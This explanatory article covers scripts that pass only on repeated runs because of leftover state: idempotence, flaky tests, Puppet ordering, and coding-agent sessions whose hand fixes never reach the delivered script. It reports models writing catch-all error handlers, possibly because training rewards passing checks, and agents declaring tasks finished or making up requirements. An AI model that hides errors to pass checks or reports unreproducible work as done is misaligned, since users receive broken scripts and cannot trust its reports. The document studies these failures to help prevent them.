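# AI-written scripts that work only after repeated runs

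## What it means for a script to depend on leftover state

A script depends on leftover state when it works only because of something that ran earlier. A previous run of the same script, or a command someone typed by hand, left behind a file, package or setting that the script uses without first creating it. The usual sign is a script that fails on a fresh machine, then succeeds on the second attempt without being edited. Programmers made this mistake long before AI systems wrote code, and AI systems can make it too because they often write and test a script on the same machine, where the results of earlier attempts pile up.

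A few lines of shell are enough to produce the effect:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
wc -l cache/words.txt || failed=1
mkdir -p cache
printf 'alpha\nbeta\n' > cache/words.txt
exit ${failed:-0}
```

The `wc` command counts the lines in a file of words, and the next two commands create the directory and the file. On a fresh machine, the count fails because the file does not exist yet. The script records the failure, continues, writes the file and exits with code 1, which by convention means failure (0 means success). On the next run the file exists, so `wc` prints 2 and the script exits with 0, even though the steps are still in the wrong order.

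A coding agent is a language model that reads and writes files and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task finished. Agents often work inside a container, an isolated software environment that people can create, save, restore and discard. The state of a script is everything outside its text that can affect its run, such as files, installed packages, environment variables, databases and running services. Leftover state is state that exists only because of an earlier run or command and that the script uses without first setting it up. A clean start is a run from a fresh machine or container that holds only what the script's instructions require. If those instructions tell the user to install Python, a script that fails without Python does not depend on leftover state.

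### Two runs and four patterns

It helps to treat a script P as a function that takes a state and returns an outcome, pass or fail, together with a new state. Starting from a clean state s₀, two runs in a row give:

P(s₀) = (o₁, s₁)

P(s₁) = (o₂, s₂)

The second run starts from whatever state the first one left. *Asserting Reliable Convergence for Configuration Management Scripts* (Hanappi, Hummer and Dustdar, 2016) uses nearly the same model for scripts that set up servers, in which each action takes a state and returns a new state and an exit code. The paper also assumes that actions are deterministic, so the same state always leads to the same result. With this assumption, the model leaves out cases where something other than P changes the state between runs. For example, a download might fail because a remote server is briefly unreachable, then work a minute later. The outcomes are again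 fail and pass, but the first run contributed nothing to the success of the second.

With two possible outcomes per run there are four patterns.

| First run | Second run | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | pass | | `mkdir -p cache`, which creates a directory unless it already exists |
| fail | pass | fail-then-pass script | the word-count script above |
| pass | fail | pass-then-fail script | `mv X Y`, which renames a file; the second time there is no X to rename |
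| fail | fail | | a script that contains only the `wc` line |

The one-line `wc` script in the last row of the table may still work in some containers. If an agent ran the `mkdir` and `printf` commands by hand earlier, the script passes every time in that container. On a fresh machine it fails every time, because it never creates the file it reads. It depends on leftover state as much as the longer script does, but rerunning it doesn't help because its first run doesn't create the missing file. Two runs from a clean start therefore don't distinguish it from a script that cannot work anywhere.

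Some testing tools produce the fail-then-pass pattern on purpose. Playwright's *Visual comparisons*, a guide to a tool for testing web pages, describes a check that compares a page with a stored screenshot. On the first run there is no screenshot, so the tool reports an error and saves one for later runs to use. Vitest's *Visual regression testing* describes the same behaviour, in which the tool also shows the developer a message to review the new image before running the tests again. The first failure gives a person the chance to check the image. Playwright's guide also tells developers to commit the saved screenshots to version control, the shared record of a project's files. The screenshots are then part of the clean start, so the first run on another machine can use them for comparison, provided that machine renders pages the same way.

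### Idempotence and convergence

An operation is idempotent when its second run leaves the state exactly as the first run left it (s₂ = s₁). This definition does not constrain the outcomes o₁ and o₂. *Nix* (2026), a paper on the package manager of that name, explains idempotence more loosely as getting the same result from several runs as from one, where "result" could mean the state, the exit code or both.

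Web standards distinguish a request's effect from its response. Fielding (2021), in *HTTP Semantics*, specifies that repeating an idempotent request has the same intended effect, "though the response might differ". MDN's *Idempotent*, a reference page for web developers, gives the example of a delete request that returns code 200 (success) the first time and 404 (not found) the next. The request is still idempotent because the item is gone after either one request or two. A request that adds a row to a table each time it arrives is not idempotent, even if the server accepts it every time.

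An idempotent script can still depend on leftover state. Suppose a script checks for a flag file and, if the file is missing, creates it and exits with an error. The first run fails but leaves the file behind, so the second run passes. The script is idempotent because the second run changes nothing. A script that appends a customer's record to a list without checking whether it is already there passes both times, but it is not idempotent because the second run adds a duplicate.

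A script in any row of the table can be idempotent. All four examples are, because a second run leaves the state as it was after the first. Even the word-count script only writes the same two words again. If each script also began by appending the date to a log that nothing reads, none of them would be idempotent, but their outcomes would stay the same. We therefore can't infer whether a script is idempotent from its pattern of outcomes, or the reverse.

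Whether a script meets the "exactly" in the definition depends on which parts of the state one compares, because rewriting a file with the same contents still changes its modification time. In *Testing Idempotence for Infrastructure as Code*, Hummer, Rosenberg and colleagues compared a fixed list that included file contents and permissions, installed packages, running services, open ports and user accounts. Under HTTP's definition, a request can still count as idempotent if the server logs each one separately.

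Hummer and colleagues also include the outcome in their definition, so they classify two of the four patterns differently. They require that once a task has succeeded, every later run also succeeds and makes no conflicting change to the state. An error followed by successes counts as idempotent; their example is a web server that has to wait until someone has configured a database on another host. The command `mv X Y` does not count because its second run fails after the first succeeds, even though the second run changes nothing.

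Hanappi and colleagues reach the same conclusion using algebra. They call an action a idempotent if a = a ▷ a, where ▷ means "run the second action only if the first succeeded". When a fail-then-pass script starts at s₀, the first run fails, so the second never happens. The combination therefore returns the same state and exit code as a single run, and the equation holds at s₀. It does not hold for a pass-then-fail script, because a single run succeeds but the combination fails.

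A script can therefore meet this definition and still fail on every clean machine. That is reasonable for the tools these researchers had in mind, which reapply a configuration on a schedule, so a later run repairs an early failure. But when someone receives a script and runs it only once, there is no later run to repair the failure.

Such tools rely on convergence, which means that repeated runs settle on a stable state. *A Theory of Closure Operators*, by Couch and Chiarini, defines an operator as convergent if there is some number k such that, from any starting state, more than k applications bring the system to a state that the operator does not change. An idempotent script settles after one run from s₀, so its second and third runs start from the same state. Because the script is deterministic, those two runs must also end the same way. An idempotent fail-then-pass script therefore keeps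 passing as long as nothing else changes the state.

A script that isn't idempotent can pass on one run and fail on the next. For example, a script might create a lock file and fail if the file is absent, but delete the file and pass if it is present. If the file is absent at first, the script will alternate between failing and passing indefinitely, and someone who stopped after two runs would think the problem had gone away.

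A script can need more than one run to settle, even if every step in it is safe to repeat. Hanappi and colleagues give an example in which the whole state is one integer. Step one leaves a negative number alone and turns anything else into 0. Step two takes the absolute value. Each step is idempotent, but the sequence is not. Running both steps in order from −1 gives 1, and running them again gives 0, where the state stays.

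The same authors define "convergence" more strictly than Couch and Chiarini do, requiring that once a script has succeeded, later runs never change the state, even for a moment. *NetAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents that configure networks, gives a worked example of why a momentary change can matter. An agent writes four lines that set up routing between two routers. One line makes every network interface passive, so that it stops exchanging routing messages, and the next line reactivates the one interface that needs them. The first application works. A second application ends in the same state, but the active interface briefly becomes passive between the two lines, and the router may lose its neighbour. A check that applies the configuration only once marks it as correct. The example does not measure how often agents write such configurations.

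A stable state also may not be a good one. The one-line `wc` script leaves the state stable because it changes nothing, but it fails on every run. GNU's (2001) description of cfengine, an early configuration tool, includes the missing condition that the system should move from any state towards an ideal one.

### The vocabulary of flaky tests

Software-testing researchers have studied a small-scale version of this problem for years. A flaky test can pass or fail on the same code. One common cause is shared state, which makes a test's outcome depend on which test ran before it. *iFixFlakies* (Shi, Lam and colleagues, 2019) classifies these order-dependent tests by whether they pass when run alone. A victim passes alone but fails after another test, the polluter, has altered the shared state. A brittle fails alone but passes after another test, the state-setter, has set up the state it needs.

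*Detecting and Evaluating Order-Dependent Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (Hashemi, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) shows the simplest form of a brittle test. One test draws the word "hi" on a page. The next checks that the page contains "hi" without drawing it. Both pass in the usual order, but the second fails when run alone.

All of these terms describe pairs of different tests. In *Preempting Flaky Tests via Non-Idempotent-Outcome Tests*, Wei, Yi and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the same test runs twice. Their shortest example is a test that checks that a variable w equals 0 and then sets w to 1. It passes the first time and fails the next because it has polluted the state it depends on. They call this a non-idempotent-outcome test, a term that concerns the test's outcome and not only the state. It is the exact counterpart of a pass-then-fail script.

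They cover the opposite case in one sentence: "If the first run fails, the test is a brittle." In the notation of Shi and colleagues, a fail-then-pass script satisfies run([P]) = FAIL and run([P] + [P]) = PASS, so it is a brittle that acts as its own state-setter. The one-line `wc` script is also a brittle, and the agent's earlier commands are its state-setter.

The terms from this research apply to scripts more readily than its numbers do. Shi and colleagues found 100 victims and 10 brittles among 110 order-dependent Java tests, but the state-setter they identified for each brittle was another test, so the count doesn't show how often code leaves behind the state that its own later runs need. Wei and colleagues ran the tests of Java and Python projects twice but removed brittles from their results, so their figures cover only tests that pass and then fail.

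Tests that run inside one program share its memory, whereas a script's memory disappears when the script exits, and only things such as files, packages, databases and services remain for the next run. Of the 55 order-dependent JavaScript tests that Hashemi and colleagues found, 42 interfered through mocks, the stand-ins that tests use in place of real components, and 13 through shared files. Those 13 more closely resemble a script that needs its own earlier run.

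### Three tests for a class of error

These failures should be called a class of error only if they share a definition, a cause and a method of detection, not just a similar appearance.

A shared definition is a rule for deciding whether any given failure counts. Under the model, one candidate is that a script P depends on leftover state if it fails from s₀ but passes from some state that differs from s₀ only by leftover state. If that other state is s₁, the script is fail-then-pass. If it is the state of an agent's container at the end of a session, the script depends on the agent's own commands. The rule's weakness is that s₀ is only as definite as the instructions that come with the script. The rule also covers the screenshot checks, where nobody has made a mistake, so it describes a kind of behaviour and would need another condition to define an error.

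There is some reason to doubt that the same slip, or the same working conditions, lies behind most cases of scripts that fail once and then pass. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) sorted the reproducibility failures of projects written by the agents Claude, Codex and Gemini. Bugs in the code, including uninitialised variables and wrong assumptions about where files were, accounted for 52.6% of the failures, and missing package specifications accounted for 10.5%. The study classified failures by the error that appeared and not by whether a second run would have succeeded, so it does not show how many involved leftover state. But it does show that failures to reproduce have a mixture of causes, and the narrower symptom of failing once and then passing could easily have a mixture too.

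A single detection procedure should find scripts that depend on leftover state and exclude other failures. Running a script twice in a row from a clean start and comparing the outcomes will find any deterministic fail-then-pass script. It will not distinguish the one-line `wc` script from a broken script, because both fail twice. Distinguishing them requires comparing a run from a clean start with a run in the container where the agent finished its work.

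## How a script comes to need its own earlier run

When a script uses something before creating it, whether a second run helps depends on how much of the first run still happened after the failure. Here are three steps in the reverse of the order they need:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
cp b.txt c.txt || failed=1
cp a.txt b.txt || failed=1
echo hello > a.txt || failed=1
exit ${failed:-0}
```

The first command needs `b.txt`, which the second creates, and the second needs `a.txt`, which the third creates. As in the word-count script, `|| failed=1` records an error and lets the script continue. From an empty directory, the runs go like this:

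| Run | Copy b to c | Copy a to b | Write a | Exit code | Files afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fails | fails | works | 1 | a |
| 2 | fails | works | works | 1 | a, b |
| 3 | works | works | works | 0 | a, b, c |

The script needs three runs because each run adds only one of the missing files. Someone who stopped after two would conclude that it could never work.

Now suppose the script stops at the first error. In shell, that means removing the three `|| failed=1` parts and putting `set -e` at the top. The first `cp` fails, and the shell exits with the directory still empty. Every later run starts from the same state, so it fails at the same `cp`.

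We can work out the number of runs for other scripts too, provided that each step succeeds whenever its inputs exist and does no harm when repeated. For each chain of steps in which every step needs the output of the one before, we count the steps that the script places ahead of the step they need. A script that continues after errors needs one more run than the highest count for any chain. In the example the count is two, so the script needs three runs. The same three steps have six possible orders. One works the first time, four need two runs, and only the full reversal needs three. If the script stops at the first error, only the correct order ever works.

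Rerunning a script can therefore fix the failure only if the step that creates the missing item still executes during the failed run. Even then, the fix may be incomplete. If the last command wrote the current time instead of "hello", the script would exit with 0 from the third run onwards, but `c.txt` would contain the time from two runs earlier.

### Tools that continue after an error

Administrators use a tool called Puppet to describe the packages, files and services that a server should have. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) explains that Puppet can set these up in any order unless the description states which depends on which. When one of them fails, Puppet carries on with the others, according to *Relationships and ordering*, Packt's guide to the tool. So if an administrator forgets to state a dependency, Puppet may try a step too early and still run the step it depends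 on afterwards.

Red Hat's *How to avoid Puppet dependency nightmares with defines* gives an invented but realistic example. A junior administrator adds a configuration file for the Apache web server without stating that the file needs the Apache package. On the first run, Puppet reports that it cannot create the file because the parent directory does not exist. The second run completes because Apache is now installed. A blog post, *Puppet Resource Order Troubles*, gives the same explanation for a failure involving the MySQL database and the apt package manager. Puppet ran the apt module later in the failed run, so the next run started from "a better state".

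The same kind of omission appears in published modules. *Detecting Missing Dependencies and Notifiers in Puppet Programs* (2019) describes one that downloads a package archive and installs it but doesn't tell Puppet to download it first. If Puppet tries the installation first, it fails with "No such file or directory". The download should still go ahead, so a second run should find the archive. In four modules, a service can start before its configuration file has the right contents. The service then runs with the wrong settings, and there may be no error to prompt a second run.

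### Scripts that stop and still need a second run

Stopping at the first error prevents a script with reversed steps from repairing itself, but it doesn't prevent every fail-then-pass script. The creating step may come before the point where the run fails or gives up. One way this happens is that a script treats creating a file and using it as alternatives:

```sh
if [ -f words.txt ]; then
  wc -l words.txt > count.txt
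else
  printf 'alpha\nbeta\n' > words.txt
fi
```

On the first run, `words.txt` is missing, so the script creates it and skips the count. On the second run, the file exists and the script writes `count.txt`. The script should have done the count both times. Both runs exit with 0, so only someone who checks for `count.txt` would notice that the first run failed.

An error handler can have the same effect. A handler is the part of a program that runs when an operation fails, and this one supplies the missing file and then gives up:

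```python
import pathlib, sys

path = pathlib.Path("limit.txt")
try:
    limit = int(path.read_text())
except FileNotFoundError:
    path.write_text("10")
    sys.exit("limit.txt was missing")
print(limit)
```

The first run creates `limit.txt` and exits with code 1. The second run reads the file, prints 10 and exits with 0. Some programs deliberately write a template and stop so that someone can fill it in. As with the stored screenshots, the first failure is meant to prompt a person to act. But if an automated process runs the program again before anyone fills in the template, the second run uses the placeholder values.

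Tests often don't run code like this handler. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, analysed 4,882 sets of proposed code changes from five coding agents. Error handling was the most consistently under-tested part, with tests missing up to 86.0% of it in Java and 81.0% in Python. Those figures don't measure how many handlers contain this mistake.

### Resources that are not ready yet

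Sometimes the steps are in the right order, but a command returns before the thing it creates is usable. *File is created only after the second run of the script*, a forum thread, concerns a script for RouterOS, the operating system of MikroTik's network routers. Shortened to its essentials, the script is:

```text
/file print file="my.txt"
/file set [find name="my.txt"] contents=[/system routerboard get model]
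```

The first line creates `my.txt` by saving a listing of the router's files in it. The second line is meant to replace that listing with the router's model name. After one run the file contained the listing, and after another it contained the model name, 951Ui-2HnD. A reply in the thread explained that the file appears only about two seconds after the command to create it. The second line therefore had no file to write to on the first run, but by the second run the file already existed. The reply recommended a two-second delay before the line that writes the model name.

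*Bad AppleScript*, by the technology writer Snell, describes a similar problem with Photoshop. Snell used scripts to resize, save and upload images. After a Photoshop update, they failed only on the first attempt to launch and use the program, because Photoshop signalled that it could accept commands before it could carry them out. Once Photoshop was running, the scripts worked.

Snell considered a fixed delay, but it was unnecessary when Photoshop was already open. A version that waited only when Photoshop was closed still failed sometimes. The script became completely reliable once Snell had it catch the error, wait five seconds and try to open the image again, which in effect moved the second run inside the script.

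In both cases the second run benefits from what the first one started and from the time that has passed since. If someone reran the original RouterOS script within a second, it might fail again. The two-run model can describe such cases only if we count an unfinished operation as part of the state.

Both scripts had also worked before without any delay, and neither Snell nor the RouterOS user had put a step in the wrong place. A script that runs successfully on one version of a program can therefore still have this fault on the next.

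It can be hard to tell why a rerun works. In *Apple Script not opening a CSV file in numbers first time*, Ron (2026) describes a script that failed to open a newly written data file in Numbers, Apple's spreadsheet program. After opening and closing the file by hand, Ron ran the unchanged script again and it worked. The first run, the opening by hand or the extra time could each have made the difference. Running the script twice without opening the file by hand in between would at least test whether that step mattered.

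A 2003 forum post, *error mailing file in script*, describes a shell script that wrote a file but did not email it. If the file was still there from the first run, the second run sent it. The poster wondered whether the script had to close the file first.

### Settings that apply only to a new shell

A script can also change a setting correctly and then fail because the change doesn't apply to the shell that is already running. Suppose the instructions tell the user to put a program called `greet` in the folder `~/tools`, and the script is:

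```sh
#!/bin/sh
set -e
echo 'export PATH="$HOME/tools:$PATH"' >> ~/.profile
greet
```

`PATH` is the list of folders in which the shell looks for programs. The script adds a folder to this list through a line in `~/.profile`, which the shell reads at login. On the first run, the shell still has the old list, so it cannot find `greet` and the script fails. A second run from the same terminal fails too, because nothing has read the new line. The script works if the user logs out and back in before running it again. Similarly, when a user is added to a group on Linux, the new membership normally applies from the next login.

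This script fails on the first run and passes on the second only if there is a new login between them. The first run saves the setting the script needs, but the second must start in an environment that has loaded it. The script is also not idempotent, because each run adds another copy of the line to `~/.profile`.

### Catch-all error handling

Of all these patterns, only the reversed steps need the script to continue after an error. For that pattern, error handling decides whether the script never works or works after a few runs. Here are the same three steps in Python, with a handler that catches almost any error and ignores it:

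```python
import pathlib, shutil

for source, target in [("b.txt", "c.txt"), ("a.txt", "b.txt")]:
    try:
        shutil.copy(source, target)
    except Exception:
        pass
pathlib.Path("a.txt").write_text("hello\n")
```

Without the handler, the script stops at the first copy every time, so its author has to fix the order before it can work. With the handler, `c.txt` appears on the third run, and the script exits with 0 on all three runs because the handler discards the errors. An author who runs it repeatedly while working on something else may see `c.txt` and conclude that the script is correct. Catch-all handling therefore makes this failure more likely, because it lets the later steps run and hides the errors.

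Coding agents might produce more scripts of this kind if they write such handlers often, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 code changes attributed in project records to five AI coding assistants. They ran automated code checkers on the files before and after each change and counted the problems it introduced. The most common was overly broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all problems and 14.9% of those in Python. In one case, Claude Code added a handler to the web-archiving program ArchiveBox that silently ignored any failure to load a data file, and the handler was removed within hours.

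These percentages are shares of the problems found, not of all scripts or all handlers. Only 9.1% of the changes introduced any problem, so at most 9.1% introduced a broad handler. The checkers also flag broad handlers that stop the program, which keeps later steps from running. The study covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, but not shell scripts, and had no comparable count for code written by people.

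In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of functions from existing projects, had four models rewrite them, and compared the results with the human originals. They then gave an agent the same follow-up task on each version. Among cases where the agent succeeded on only one version, the odds that it was the human one were 1.83 times as high when the two versions differed in input checks, silent fallbacks or error handling.

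That finding suggests that agents' error handling can cause trouble later, but it does not show that agents favour catch-all handlers. The three categories include both extra checks that raise an error, which make a program more likely to stop, and silent fallbacks, which let it continue with a substitute value.

Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. *A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation by Large Language Models* (2025) found that an average of 43.1% of model-written code was less robust than the human reference. One recurring problem was missing error handling around file operations and directory creation. A script without it tends to stop at the first error, so if its steps are in the wrong order, it will never work, however many times it is run.

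Training may be one reason agents write catch-all handlers. *Beware LLMs pathological guardrailing*, an opinion post, argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for code that passes checks, penalises crashes and failed tests. A model can then score better by catching an error and returning a default value. In the post's example, a failed database query returns 0, so the calling code cannot distinguish the failure from a real zero. The mechanism is plausible, but the post supports it with the writer's experience, not measurements.

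None of these sources counts error handlers that let a script continue past a failed step to a later one that creates what the failed step needed. The claim that agents' error handling makes scripts that fail on the first run and pass on a later one more common is therefore an inference.

### Steps that break the second run

The opposite mistakes produce a script that works the first time but fails or does damage when run again. In most of these mistakes, the author assumed the script would start on a clean machine.

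| Step | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir build` | creates the directory | fails because the directory exists |
| `echo 'limit=10' >> app.conf` | adds a line | adds the same line again |
| `INSERT INTO users VALUES (1, 'Ada')` | adds a database row | fails if the first column must be unique; otherwise adds a duplicate |
| copy a file, then delete the original | works | fails because the original is gone |

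The last row is an example from Shambaugh and colleagues, who point out that each of its two steps is safe to repeat by itself. Appending and inserting can be harder to notice than the other two because the second run may pass. *Make the work idempotent*, a lesson on automating everyday tasks, describes a similar script that adds the date to a screenshot's name each time it runs. After two runs, the file is called `acme-2026-08-03-2026-08-03.png`.

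The same lesson warns against recording that work is done before doing it:

```sh
[ -f done ] && exit 0
touch done
cp source.txt result.txt
```

Suppose `source.txt` is on a network drive that is briefly unavailable. The first run creates the file `done`, fails to copy anything and exits with code 1. The second run exits with 0 because `done` exists. These exit codes match those of a fail-then-pass script, but `result.txt` still doesn't exist, and no later run will create it. Anyone who checked only the exit codes would conclude that rerunning had fixed the problem.

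Writing the marker later doesn't always help. Hummer and colleagues found an example in a script that installs the Tomcat web server. Step 16 copies configuration files unless a marker file exists. Step 21 changes the owner of one of the copied files, and step 23 creates the marker. If a run stops between steps 21 and 23, the next run tries to copy the files again and fails because it no longer has permission to overwrite the one whose owner changed.

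Hummer and colleagues tested 298 packages of setup scripts for Chef, a tool similar to Puppet, counting different versions of the same package separately. They found that 92 contained at least one task that was not idempotent. This count includes tasks that succeed again but make another change, so at most 92 of the packages would fail on a second run.

When a script contains both kinds of mistake, one can prevent recovery from the other. Suppose the word-count script used plain `mkdir cache` and recorded an error from that command as well. The first run would fail because the words file was missing. The second would count the words but fail because the directory already existed. The script would never exit with 0, even with every file it needed in place.

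### Programs that need several passes

Some programs, such as the typesetting program LaTeX, need more than one run by design. An author can write "see page" followed by a reference to a later section. On the first run, LaTeX reaches the reference before it has determined the section's page number, so it prints question marks instead. When it reaches the section, it records the page number in an auxiliary file, and it warns the author to run it again. The second run reads that file and prints the number. If the document has a table of contents, filling it in can push the text onto later pages, so the author may need a third run to correct the numbers.

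The first LaTeX run normally exits with 0 despite the question marks, so someone who checked only the exit code would see two successful runs. Reordering the steps would not remove the need for another pass, because the page numbers depend on the finished layout and the layout depends partly on the page numbers. The three-step example has no such circular dependency, so writing `a.txt` first and `c.txt` last makes one run enough.

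Some legitimate cases are not circular. With the screenshot checks, or the web server that waits for a database on another host, the first run cannot finish the job because something outside the script has not happened yet.

Repeated LaTeX runs are part of the procedure if the instructions tell the user to rerun it until the cross-reference warning disappears. But a build script that runs LaTeX once and delivers the result is faulty, because it relies on an auxiliary file from an earlier run to fill in the cross-reference numbers. That file exists on its author's machine, but on a fresh machine the document has question marks where the numbers should be.

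## How an agent's working session hides a missing step

A script may also need something that none of its runs creates, and an agent can supply it without noticing. Suppose someone asks an agent for a script that copies the total from `data.json`, a file that comes with the task, into a folder named `out`. The agent writes `total.sh`, using `jq`, a program that extracts values from data files:

```sh
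#!/bin/sh
jq '.total' data.json > out/total.txt
```

In a fresh container, the session might continue like this:

| Step | Command | Result | What it leaves in the container |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `sh total.sh` | fails because there is no folder `out` | nothing |
| 2 | `mkdir out` | works | the folder |
| 3 | `sh total.sh` | fails because there is no program `jq` | an empty `out/total.txt` |
| 4 | `apt-get update && apt-get install -y jq` | works | `jq` |
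| 5 | `sh total.sh` | works and exits with 0 | the total in `out/total.txt` |

The shell opens the output file before it tries to run `jq`, so the missing folder causes the first error.

After step 5 the agent judges the task finished and delivers `total.sh`, which has not changed since before step 1. Like the one-line `wc` script in the first section, it fails every time on another machine. The folder is leftover state, and so is `jq` unless the instructions tell the user to install it.

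Each of the agent's commands was a sensible response to the previous error. After step 1, the agent could have added `mkdir -p out` to the script or run `mkdir out` in the container. The next run gets past that point either way, so its result gives the agent no reason to prefer changing the script, which is the only fix that other people will receive.

An earlier draft of the script can leave the same gap. Suppose the first version contained `mkdir -p out`, and the agent later dropped that line in a rewrite. The folder still exists from the earlier run, so the new version passes. The agent made no repairs by hand, so searching the session log for them would not reveal the missing line.

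### Two sessions with the same last line

The word-count script from the first section, which counts the words before it writes them, can produce a log that ends the same way. The agent runs it, sees an error, runs it again and gets exit code 0.

| | Word-count script | `total.sh` |
|---|---|---|
| First run | fails | fails |
| What the agent does before the last run | nothing | creates `out` and installs `jq` |
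| Last line of the log | the script exits with 0 | the script exits with 0 |
| Two runs from a clean start | fail, then pass | fail, then fail |

Someone who reads only the last line of the log cannot tell these scripts from each other or from a correct script. The rest of the log usually helps, but it can also be misleading. After the word-count script's first failure, an agent might read that `cache/words.txt` does not exist, type `mkdir -p cache` and run the script again. The second run passes because the first had already created both the folder and the file. The agent's command did nothing, but someone reading the log could think it fixed the script.

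### What a session supplies

In real projects, some of the missing pieces were on the machine before the session began. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, turned recorded sessions between developers and coding agents into test tasks. They had to rebuild each project's environment, and the project's own list of dependencies was often not enough, because developers and agents routinely used unlisted tools already installed on the developer's machine, such as the database program `sqlite3`. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, call a dependency "hidden" when a program needs it but nobody declared it.

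Lu and colleagues recovered the missing tools from the session transcripts. A language model read the commands and proposed tools that the project might need, and a simple text search then rejected any whose name did not appear in the transcript. This method requires the transcript, which a person who receives only the finished code does not have.

Other state is lost even though the container survives. Suppose an agent runs `export DATA_DIR=/srv/data` and then runs a script that reads `DATA_DIR`. If the harness keeps one shell open for the whole session, the variable stays set and the script works. When a person later opens a new shell in the same container, the variable is gone and the script fails, although every file and package is still there.

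*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested OpenHands, a coding agent, on 93 tasks. Each task started from a bare Linux system and asked the agent to install packages, resolve version conflicts, set up databases or configure background services. One of the agent's systematic failures was making environment changes that did not persist, which the paper says disrupts work shared by people and agents. The agent also installed tools incompletely and made up requirements. Depending on the model, it succeeded on 38.9% to 57.4% of the tasks that involved setting up a software project and on 20.0% to 53.3% of the database tasks. Those rates reflect failures of every kind, so they don't measure how often a setting failed to persist.

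Settings can also be lost when a session starts. In *Controlling $PATH in Cursor Cloud Agents*, a support thread for the coding tool Cursor, a user had added a folder to `PATH` in a Dockerfile (the instructions for building a container). According to the thread, Cursor's cloud agents reset `PATH` when they start, so the agent's shell never received the setting. The suggested workaround was to put it in `.bashrc`, which the agent's shell does read. An agent that met this problem could easily fix `PATH` by hand and leave the cause in place.

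### Writing repairs back into the script

A harness can prevent the `total.sh` mistake by copying each successful repair into the script and then testing the script outside the session. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that does this for environment setup, which means installing whatever a software project needs before anyone can run or test it. The harness produces an ordered series of shell scripts that should rebuild the environment in a fresh container.

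HerAgent first has the agent read the project's files, without changing anything, to learn what the project needs and how to test it. The agent then divides the setup into blocks, each a group of commands with a single purpose, such as installing system packages or preparing the test tools. Every block includes a check. The block for the test tools, for example, might check whether the test program can find the project's tests. Each block also has a "prelude" for shell settings such as `PATH`, so these become part of the written record.

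HerAgent runs the blocks in order. If a block's commands and its check both succeed, the harness saves the container as a checkpoint that it can restore later. If either fails, the agent tries a repair in the live container. Once a repair works, HerAgent does three things:

1. It writes the repair into the block's script or prelude.
2. It restores the checkpoint from before the block started.
3. It runs the revised block again, and accepts the repair only if this run succeeds.

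In the `total.sh` session, the second step would remove the `out` folder that the agent had made by hand. The next run would start in a container without that folder, so the script itself would have to include `mkdir out`.

Sometimes the block that needs repair comes before the one that fails. Li and colleagues describe an attempt to set up DataHub, a project written in several programming languages. The seventh command installed version 17 of Node, which runs JavaScript, but that version was incompatible with a tool the project uses to build its web pages. The error appeared only at the fourteenth command. Undoing that command would leave the wrong version of Node installed. HerAgent can instead return to the checkpoint before the block that installed Node, correct that block and run the later ones again.

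When every block has passed, HerAgent runs the whole series in a fresh container. This replay is meant to catch anything the session supplied and the scripts left out, including environment variables, changes of directory, cached packages and commands the agent typed but never recorded.

### What happens without the written record

Li and colleagues also tested versions of HerAgent with parts removed or replaced, a procedure known as ablation. They used the 54 project-setup tasks from SetupBench and the model GPT-5.4. Each version had three attempts at a project, which counted as a success if at least one attempt succeeded. Converted from percentages to numbers of projects, the results were:

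| Version | Worked in the live container | Worked on clean replay | Passed SetupBench's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HerAgent | 52 (96.3%) | 52 (96.3%) | 49 (90.7%) |
| Blocks, repairs not written back | 36 (66.7%) | 20 (37.0%) | 14 (25.9%) |
| Blocks, failed block written anew | 52 (96.3%) | 49 (90.7%) | 40 (74.1%) |
| Eight arbitrary chunks instead of blocks | 39 (72.2%) | 37 (68.5%) | 26 (48.1%) |
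| One command at a time, repairs written back | 48 (88.9%) | 47 (87.0%) | 42 (77.8%) |
| One command at a time, failures undone | 38 (70.4%) | 37 (68.5%) | 29 (53.7%) |
| Whole script written anew after a failure | 30 (55.6%) | 29 (53.7%) | 25 (46.3%) |

When HerAgent did not record its repairs, 36 projects worked in the live container but only 20 worked in the clean replay. Every other version lost three or fewer projects. The version that ran one command at a time and recorded its repairs lost only one, so a setup can be replayable without grouping commands into blocks. Blocks do seem to help get the setup right, since the full system passed SetupBench's check on seven more projects than that version.

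The clean-replay column depends on checks that the model wrote for its own blocks. SetupBench's external check is stricter. Of the 20 projects that still worked on replay without written repairs, six failed it. Even with the full system, three projects failed it, although none had failed on replay.

Li and colleagues deliberately kept the repairs out of the scripts. An ordinary agent might add most of its repairs to the script unprompted. The drop from 36 to 20 therefore shows how much hidden state can contribute to an apparent success, but doesn't measure how often agents forget a step. Environment setup also consists almost entirely of changing state, so more can probably be missing from a setup script than from one that processes a file.

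Agents have many chances to forget a step. In 61.7% of HerAgent's successful runs on the SetupBench projects, the agent changed something after a failure, and the finished script had to include that change.

The full HerAgent system also set up more of the same 54 projects than OpenHands. With GPT-4.1, OpenHands set up 25 projects (46.3%) and HerAgent 38 (70.4%). OpenHands's best published result was 31 (57.4%), with Claude 4 Sonnet, and HerAgent reached 49 with the newer GPT-5.4. Part of the gap comes from how HerAgent's successes were counted. Its 38 projects with GPT-4.1 include every project that worked in any of three separate rounds of attempts. The individual rounds succeeded on 26, 34 and 35 projects, so the first was only one project ahead of OpenHands. The comparison is also between two complete systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of writing repairs back.

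### Other ways to keep a record

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) describes how Repo2Run, an earlier system for preparing Python projects, records commands instead of blocks. Repo2Run saves a snapshot before any command that might change the container. If the command exits with an error, it usually restores the snapshot to undo the command's changes. When the project's tests are ready to run, it turns the remaining commands into a Dockerfile and builds a new container from it.

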